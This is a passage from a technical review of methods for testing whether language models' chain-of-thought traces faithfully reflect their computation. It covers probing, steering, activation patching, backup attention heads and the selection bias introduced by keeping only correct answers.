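| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The answer was hardest to predict on the task where reasoning helped most. For the other four models, the AUC on logical deduction was only 0.688 to 0.778. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) lists other recent studies that decode a model's decisions, including decisions to call an external tool, from its states before it writes anything.

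Successful prediction doesn't establish that the model uses the early answer, because the model could encode that answer and still derive its final answer from the written reasoning. To test whether it does, Cox and colleagues *steered* the models by adding a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and correct "no" answers towards "yes". For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

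For every model and task, steering along w changed more answers than steering along random vectors. The effect of the random vectors levelled off at about 50% changed answers, as expected if a strong disturbance reduces a model to guessing. The gap was widest for the two largest models, because random vectors affected them less. In a separate test on a reasoning model, both kinds of steering changed few answers, so the finding may not extend to models trained to reason at length.

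### Does the early answer act through the trace?

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. Some showed what the researchers call *confabulation*, in which the steered model stated a false premise that supported the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others showed what they call *non-entailment*, in which the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. A natural reading is that steering affected the answer through the trace in cases of confabulation and bypassed the trace in cases of non-entailment.

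The experiment can't confirm this reading, because the steering continued both while the model wrote the trace and while it answered. After the sentence about Messi, the model might have changed its answer because of the false premise, or because the steering was still pushing it towards "yes". A crossed design would separate these explanations by steering the model only during the trace in one condition and only at the answer in another. In the trace-only condition, the experimenter would again have to choose between keeping the steered hidden states and having the model recompute the states from the trace's text.

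When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with "...", at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they introduced a mistake into the trace that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, although reasoning had contributed least to accuracy on that task. The models could evidently answer these questions without the trace and still follow a misleading one, so a model can reach an answer early and change it during the reasoning. Because the prompt and the trace can each supply the answer, these results don't show how much the models used the trace in ordinary runs.

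### Arithmetic worked out during the trace

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a different result with multi-step arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three examples in the prompt show the model how to copy the equations, work out that B = 5, substitute it, and conclude that A = 6. They trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no arithmetic expressions with the training set.

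For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace identified the final value of A in 17.9% of these problems. During the trace, probes identified it in at least 97%. Results for eight other models were similar. Before the trace, the intermediate value B was easier to decode than A, with accuracies of 50.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models may therefore have begun part of the calculation while reading the problem. When a problem included an equation that wasn't needed for the answer, no probe decoded its result reliably at any point.

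To test for causation, Kudo and colleagues ran the model on two problems with different answers, then inserted hidden states from the first run into the second while keeping the second run's words fixed. Each insertion covered one equation and four layers. If the output changed to the first problem's answer, the inserted states had carried that answer.

Insertions in the trace often had this effect, especially in the most recent equation containing the necessary number. Insertions in the problem statement had little effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the trace faithfully reflects the computation. The experiment supports the claim that the trace's states strongly influence the answer. The small effect of insertions in the problem statement is less informative about the rest of the process, because the unchanged trace already contained the intermediate results. Kudo and colleagues also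 did not study how the prompt influences the trace.

Differences between their tasks help reconcile the two studies. Kudo and colleagues point out that many of Cox's questions require only factual or everyday knowledge, while the logical deduction task resembles their arithmetic, and early probes did worse on it too. Whether the answer is available before the trace seems to depend mainly on whether the model can work it out without writing. Both studies look only for information that a linear probe can extract, so a failed probe doesn't rule out an early answer stored in a more complicated form.

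### When the test changes the mechanism

Editing a model's text or hidden states may change how the model works during the test. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using gpt-oss-20b to add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model adds 400, then 30, then 5 in its reasoning trace. The researchers might change "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and check whether the model continues with 641, which follows from the edit, or with the original 541.

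Averaged over five steps, the output followed the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time. The model may never have depended on these steps, or it may normally depend on them but stop when a number looks wrong. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely and labelled 60 continuations by hand. Of these, 73.3% explicitly corrected the error and only 3.3% carried it through to the final answer.

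To distinguish the two explanations, they controlled the model's *attention pattern*, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. They took attention patterns from unedited runs on other additions and imposed them on the edited runs. The results for the second addition step were:

| Attention in the edited run | Output follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
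| Imposed from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Imposed from unedited runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control. Attention from other edited runs did not have a similar effect, so imposing a pattern is not enough by itself to make the model follow the edit. The results suggest that the model normally relies on this step and that the edit redirects its attention elsewhere. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the number's hidden state at one layer at a time. The output followed the edit mainly when they did this in layers 5 to 19. Earlier replacements may give the model time to adapt, while later ones may come after it has used the number.

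Kang and colleagues argue that it may be hard in general to verify by intervention how models work in ordinary use. The results also fit a narrower conclusion, that the measured effect depends on how the experiment treats attention, which lies between the edited number and the output. Letting attention respond to the edit shows what happens when a trace contains an error, while holding it fixed comes closer to showing how the model uses a correct trace. Neither measurement describes all uses of the step. The evidence also comes mainly from one step of an easy task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern.

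### Activation patching

Kudo's insertions are an example of *activation patching*, in which an experimenter replaces part of a network's internal activity with the activity from another run. Researchers often patch a single *attention head*, a small unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. Each head adds its output to a running total that also carries other information to later layers. A head is therefore a mediator that information can bypass, just as the prompt can affect the answer without going through the trace if the prompt remains in context.

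There are two ways to patch. *Noising* starts with the clean prompt and gives one head M the output it would have had under the altered prompt. *Denoising* starts with the altered prompt and restores the head's clean output:

noising = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) = pure indirect effect + interaction

denoising = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) = pure indirect effect

Noising includes the interaction between the head and the rest of the network, because the rest is still processing the clean prompt and the head's contribution may depend on that processing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that researchers usually use noising but often interpret the result as the head's effect alone.

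They also derive a formula for the size of the interaction:

interaction = δ_M × H × δ_B

Here the vector δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, the vector δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the matrix H measures the curvature of the later layers, or how far they depart from adding the two changes. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers combine them additively.

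The choice of altered prompt therefore affects how well the two methods agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by noising and by denoising, and calculated the correlation between the rankings:

| Task | Model | Altered prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Identifying who receives something | GPT-2 small | two names exchanged | 0.919 |
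| Identifying who receives something | GPT-2 small | different names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| Identifying who receives something | GPT-2 medium | different names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | a substantially different prompt | 0.10 |

A head's importance under one method barely predicts its importance under the other (correlation 0.10). Choosing very similar prompts avoids this disagreement but can hide relevant heads. In the second row, swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so the test can miss heads that detect repetition.

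### Twenty-six heads and all 144

The task of identifying who receives something has a well-studied *circuit*, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The outcome is the difference between the scores the model assigns to the two names. One head that copies the correct name has the largest pure indirect effect, 2.575, but its interaction is −2.281. Noising measures the sum of the two, 0.294, which ranks the head twelfth.

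Denoising has the opposite problem. The heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect when an experimenter restores one of them alone, because the later heads that use their output are still processing the altered prompt. Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26 and denoising ranks only one there, but neither ranking reliably identifies the heads that matter.

Replacing the outputs of more attention heads can have a smaller effect. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Replacing the outputs of those 26 with their outputs from the altered prompt reduced the score difference by 4.75. Doing the same for all 144 reduced it by only 3.68, and had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

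Patching all 144 heads reduced the score difference less than patching only the 26 in the circuit. Both measurements are valid, and the other 118 heads explain the discrepancy. With the circuit intact, patching these 118 reduced the score difference by 1.44, so they had been helping. With the circuit already patched, patching them increased it by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Adding the two groups' separate losses gives 6.19, which overstates the joint loss.

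### Backup components

Other heads are nearly inactive until the main heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by *ablating* heads, which here means setting their contributions to zero. Ablating the three main heads that copy the correct name reduced the score difference only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated, and their direct contribution to the correct name rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations.

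To confirm that the backups were responsible, the researchers ablated the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. This lowered the score difference by a further 0.57. Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backup heads by measuring how much each head's effect grows when the main heads are ablated. The method separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

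Some heads labelled as backups don't work this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three whose effects hardly changed when they patched the main heads, while a fourth's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. They patched in outputs from an altered prompt instead of zeros, which may explain part of the difference.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare backups to a standard problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. It does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The researchers applied the same idea to the circuit by holding later components at their original values while patching earlier ones. This raised the main group of heads' score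 from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In a study of sycophancy, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that ablating six important heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating each one separately. The paper attributes this to the heads compensating for one another, but compensation should make the separate effects small and the joint effect large. The result fits better if the heads work in sequence, so that removing one already disables the others, or if there is a limit to how much the output can change.

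The outcome measure can also make heads look like backups for one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads that favour a model's prior knowledge when it conflicts with an image. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated the whole group didn't change when they ablated any single head. But single ablations shifted the scores behind the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Many small contributions could produce this result even if no head took over from another. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of answers that changed only under group ablation was just 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

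### From heads to prompts and traces

The algebra of patching also applies to a crossed design, with the trace as the patched component. Pasting the desert trace under the clean prompt is noising, and pasting the Antarctica trace under the hint is denoising. An experimenter who ranks several hints by how much their traces matter can therefore get a different order depending on which method she uses. Backup heads are a concrete mechanism for redundancy, since a route that looks inactive in ordinary runs can take over when another fails.

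Using similar prompts limits interaction less when the mediator is a reasoning trace. Within a single pass through the network, changing one word of the prompt often changes an attention head's output only slightly, which limits the interaction. A trace is a long series of sampled tokens, and a small change in one token's probability can lead to a very different trace. Two almost identical prompts can therefore produce traces on different topics, such as deserts and snowfall.

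The crossed design needs only four conditions for one pair of prompts and their traces. By contrast, GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger groups, so researchers can't test every combination in a large network. Traces present the same problem if the experimenter splits them into 100 steps and wants to know how the steps work together.

A transplanted trace is also text the model wrote, whereas patching can put a network in a state that no input would produce. But a trace that contradicts its new prompt may trigger the kind of shift in attention that Kang and colleagues found. A correction may appear in the text if the model can keep writing, but if it has to answer at once, any correction happens internally, and only an experiment on the hidden states could detect it.

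Such experiments require access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models. With those models, an experimenter can fix only the words of the trace, so the estimated direct effect includes any influence the prompt has on the answer through the hidden states over the trace. This can make the estimate too small as well as too large, because the influence through the states may work against the rest of the prompt's direct effect.

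## Distortion from selecting cases by their answer

Some studies set the prompt, the trace or the hidden states, and also keep only the cases that the model answered correctly. This fixes the answer by selection rather than intervention. It does not change the remaining cases, but the prompt and the trace both influence which cases remain.

### Links that the filter creates or hides

Suppose a model answers questions with four options, and half the prompts contain a shortcut, such as a hint that is always right and that the model always follows. Without the shortcut, the model is right whenever its reasoning is sound, and otherwise guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The shortcut has no effect on the reasoning, so half the traces are sound under either prompt:

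| Prompt | Correct after a sound trace | Correct after an unsound trace | Sound traces, all runs | Sound traces, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| No shortcut | 100 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 50% | 80% |

The model usually needed sound reasoning to answer correctly unless the shortcut was present. Looking only at correct answers would therefore make it seem that the shortcut worsens the model's reasoning. Statisticians call the answer a *collider* because the arrows from its two causes, the shortcut and the reasoning, meet at it in a causal diagram. Selecting on a collider can make its causes look related when they aren't.

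The filter can also hide a real link. Suppose the shortcut improves the reasoning, so that 160 of 200 traces (80%) are sound with it and 100 of 200 (50%) without it. With the shortcut, all 200 answers are correct, and 80% of them follow sound traces. Without it, 125 answers are correct, and 100 of those follow sound traces, which is also 80%. The difference of 30 percentage points therefore does not appear among the correct answers.

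### Why researchers filter

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step of a trace, cut off the rest and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. They keep only cases with a correct final answer, so that the score reflects dependence on the reasoning and not general ability. The concern is reasonable, since a wrong model's confidence in the correct answer has little room to fall. But the paper also reports a score for Gemma-2-9B on a bracket-matching task where the model's reported accuracy is 0%, so it is unclear which cases passed the filter.

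Ye and colleagues describe keeping only correct answers as standard practice, citing Lanham and colleagues and Paul and colleagues. Pan and Pan (2026) reviewed 18 papers, including those two, in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They found that neither of the two restricted its main measurements to correct answers, though two other papers did so in one analysis each. Some papers selected cases by their answer in other ways, such as keeping only those where a hint had changed it. The review compares methods and doesn't estimate how common each one is.

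### Filtered and unfiltered estimates

Pan and Pan work out how much the filter changes a score. For each case, let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the model gives the right new answer after an edit and 0 otherwise. The two estimates are:

unfiltered estimate = average of A over all cases

filtered estimate = average of A over cases with C = 1

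The filtered estimate equals E[AC]/E[C], where E means the average over all cases. Subtracting the unfiltered estimate, E[A], gives:

gap = (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when the model follows edits more often on problems it originally solved. This formula needs no assumptions about how the model works. The same gap can be written in a form that is easier to read:

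gap = share of wrong answers × (rate of A among correct cases − rate of A among wrong cases)

The gap is therefore zero if the model answers every case correctly, or if it follows edits equally often in correct and wrong cases. It can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so at 95% accuracy the filter can shift the score by at most 5 percentage points.

### The gap in arithmetic problems

To measure the gap, an experimenter needs to know the right response to an edit even when the original answer was wrong. Pan and Pan use arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They replace one step with a given value, such as "S3 = 12", and a program calculates the new answer, much as a fixed rule does in the rubric tasks of Somov and colleagues. The results for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems were:

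| | Followed the edit | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The filtered estimate is 299/515, or 58.1%, and the unfiltered one is 507/1,000, or 50.7%. Three other models also had positive gaps:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
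| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

In each case the filter makes the model look more faithful. Two of the intervals include zero, but the pooled evidence is strong. The pooled odds of following the edit were 1.7 times as high on problems the model had solved in their original form as on those it had not. Two other models answered every problem correctly, so by the formula their gap was zero.

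Difficulty explains part of the gap. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of problems with one editable operation and followed the edit in 92% of them. With seven operations, these figures fell to 42% and 32%. Keeping only correct answers therefore retains a larger share of the easy problems than of the hard ones. Differences in the number of operations account for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

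Pan and Pan change a line of the problem statement and have the model reason from scratch. In the terms of the crossed design, they measure the total effect of a prompt change, but they don't test whether the answer depends on a stored trace. A model that is good at arithmetic will tend to solve both versions of a problem however it uses its trace, so we should expect some positive association between its results on the two versions. The formula applies to any yes-or-no measure of faithfulness, but the gap could be a different size in a test that edits traces.

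Human labels of ordinary traces show a similar pattern. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label 1,183 traces from four models on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. The experts judged 76.6% of the traces with correct answers to be faithful (605 of 790), but only 48.1% of those with wrong answers (189 of 393). The rate for all traces is 67.1%, so keeping only those with correct answers would have raised it by 9.5 points. However, the experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, and may have looked harder for faults when the answer was wrong.

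### The planted cue

Pan and Pan also designed their problems to test the mechanism in the shortcut example, by planting a cue that states an answer and is correct with a chosen probability. The edit does not change the cue, so a model that copies the cue can answer the original problem correctly and then fail to follow the edit.

The cue's reliability was fixed at 0.7 in the main runs, and the detector found no copying. But the detector can't catch a model that silently uses a correct cue, so copying may still have occurred. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the edit about equally often whether the cue had been correct (53.8%) or not (55.4%), but similar rates are also possible if it used both correct and incorrect cues. The observed gaps are therefore not evidence that shortcuts distort filtered scores, although the theory implies that they can.

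Stronger wording did make some models copy a cue from the prompt. When told to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in all 12 cases and GLM-5.2 in none of 5. A filter that keeps only correct answers would discard all 12 of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro cases. In a different probe, GLM-5.3 copied the cue in 5 of 50 cases. The cue was correct each time, so the filter would keep all five.

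In theory, shortcuts can reverse the ranking of two models. In one calculation, the first model relies on its trace in 45% of cases and the second in 70%, yet the first has the higher filtered score, 50.4% against 30.8%. The example assumes that the first model usually has a shortcut available, that the second almost never does, and that a model relying on its trace without a shortcut is right only 0.1% of the time. When Pan and Pan raised that accuracy to 10%, only 3 of 39,999 combinations of settings produced a reversal, so this risk seems confined to unusual conditions.

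### What to do instead of filtering

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case whenever the right response to the edit is known. When it isn't known, as with most questions in ordinary language, they advise researchers to state which cases a score covers and to report both estimates if possible. Statistical correction is a weaker remedy. Giving more weight to correct answers from the harder groups removed only 23% to 34% of GLM-5.3's gap.

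Ye and colleagues filtered cases because of a worry about ability, which scoring every case doesn't resolve. A model that follows an edit after getting the original problem wrong may be relying partly on its reasoning, or its answer may have changed by coincidence. A better way to separate ability from reliance is to group the questions by a measure of difficulty fixed before the model runs, and report accuracy next to the faithfulness score in each group. The filtered estimate is still the right one for someone who checks every answer independently and wants to know only about the traces behind correct answers.

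### Effect and selection

Selection can also distort a comparison if the experimenter applies it to only one side. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from image generation. The paper's main model, BAGEL, can write text before generating an image. The test prompts describe a subject without naming it, and another model scores each image from 0 to 2.

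In one condition, the researchers replaced the passage with BAGEL's own one-line guess at the subject. For the prompts where the guess was right, the average score was 1.266. Without any passage, the average over all prompts was 0.874, which suggests a benefit of 0.392. But the prompts that BAGEL could name were also easier to draw, with an average of 0.940 even without a passage. The apparent benefit splits into two parts:

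apparent benefit = effect on the selected prompts + selection

0.392 = (1.266 − 0.940) + (0.940 − 0.874) = 0.326 + 0.066

Selection therefore accounts for about a sixth of the apparent benefit. Xu and colleagues report 0.326 and give 0.392 only as the figure that a careless comparison would have produced. They could safely select on the guess because BAGEL made it once per prompt, before they chose what to put in the passage, so the same selected prompts appear on both sides of the comparison.

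Selecting cases by the outcome itself is riskier. Xu and colleagues also grouped prompts by how well BAGEL drew them without a passage. BAGEL's own reasoning raised the score by 0.61 on the prompts it had failed unaided and lowered it by 0.07 on those it had drawn successfully. A study limited to the successes would have shown no benefit from the reasoning.

They formed these groups using one random seed and measured the effects using another, because some successes are due to luck. Experiments on language models need the same precaution. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 70% of the time, whatever its trace contains. If the experimenter keeps only the questions the model got right in the intact run and compares that run with an edited one, accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 70%. A second intact run on the selected questions would also give about 70%, showing that the edit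 had no effect.

### Testing the metrics

Even with every case included, a faithfulness metric may not measure faithfulness. Checking this requires cases where researchers know what determined the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by editing what a model knows. For example, one model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first model. Because both models give the same answer, a metric can't succeed just by tracking whether the answer is correct.

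A metric's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, so a coin flip would score 0.5. The researchers tested seven metrics on four tasks, including the trace tests introduced by Lanham and colleagues. Two of the tasks gave these results:

| Change to the trace | Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | Fact-checking, Gemma-2-9B | Object counting, Qwen2.5-7B | Object counting, Gemma-2-9B |
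|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replaced with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Mistake added | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrased | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but was significantly better than chance in only five. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

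Some of the weakness may come from the test. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by adding the new fact to the prompt. The model can then read in the prompt that Rihanna is a researcher, whatever happens to the trace, so redundancy could hide the trace's influence. Editing the model's weights instead gave even lower scores on average, but a model with the fact in its weights doesn't need the trace either. A check suggested that the edits often hadn't worked on an analogy task. The main tests also used explanations made to match the edits rather than the edited models' own, although the metrics generally scored even lower on the models' own explanations.

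The yes-or-no versions of the metrics did far worse. On fact-checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of the dots test scored 0.008, while the version that measures the change in the model's confidence scored 0.824. The low score is mostly due to ties. If neither answer changes, a yes-or-no metric gives both explanations the same rating, and the scoring counts that as a failure. A coin flip is therefore not a fair baseline for these versions, but the ties do show that they often can't distinguish between two explanations.

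Shen and colleagues instead used their expert labels as the standard and reported F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. For Llama-3.1-8B's traces on logic questions, adding mistakes scored 47.9 at detecting unfaithful traces, compared with 35.4 for random guessing and 77.7 for a language model that judged the whole trace. The judge read the same text as the experts, so some of its advantage is expected. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) questions any use of human labels, because people can't see the computation that a trace is supposed to reflect.

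Jia and colleagues used a weaker check, testing whether their metrics ranked two models in the expected order of faithfulness. All the metrics found a significant difference between the models, but one based on blocking attention ranked them in the wrong order.

Another approach is to choose tasks whose output reveals the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this method to Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, and cautions that the ground truth it provides is still specific to particular tasks. Pan and Pan say their benchmark consists of responses that are correct outright or that follow a wrong hint. This again selects cases by their answer, so a metric's performance on them may not carry over to the responses left out.
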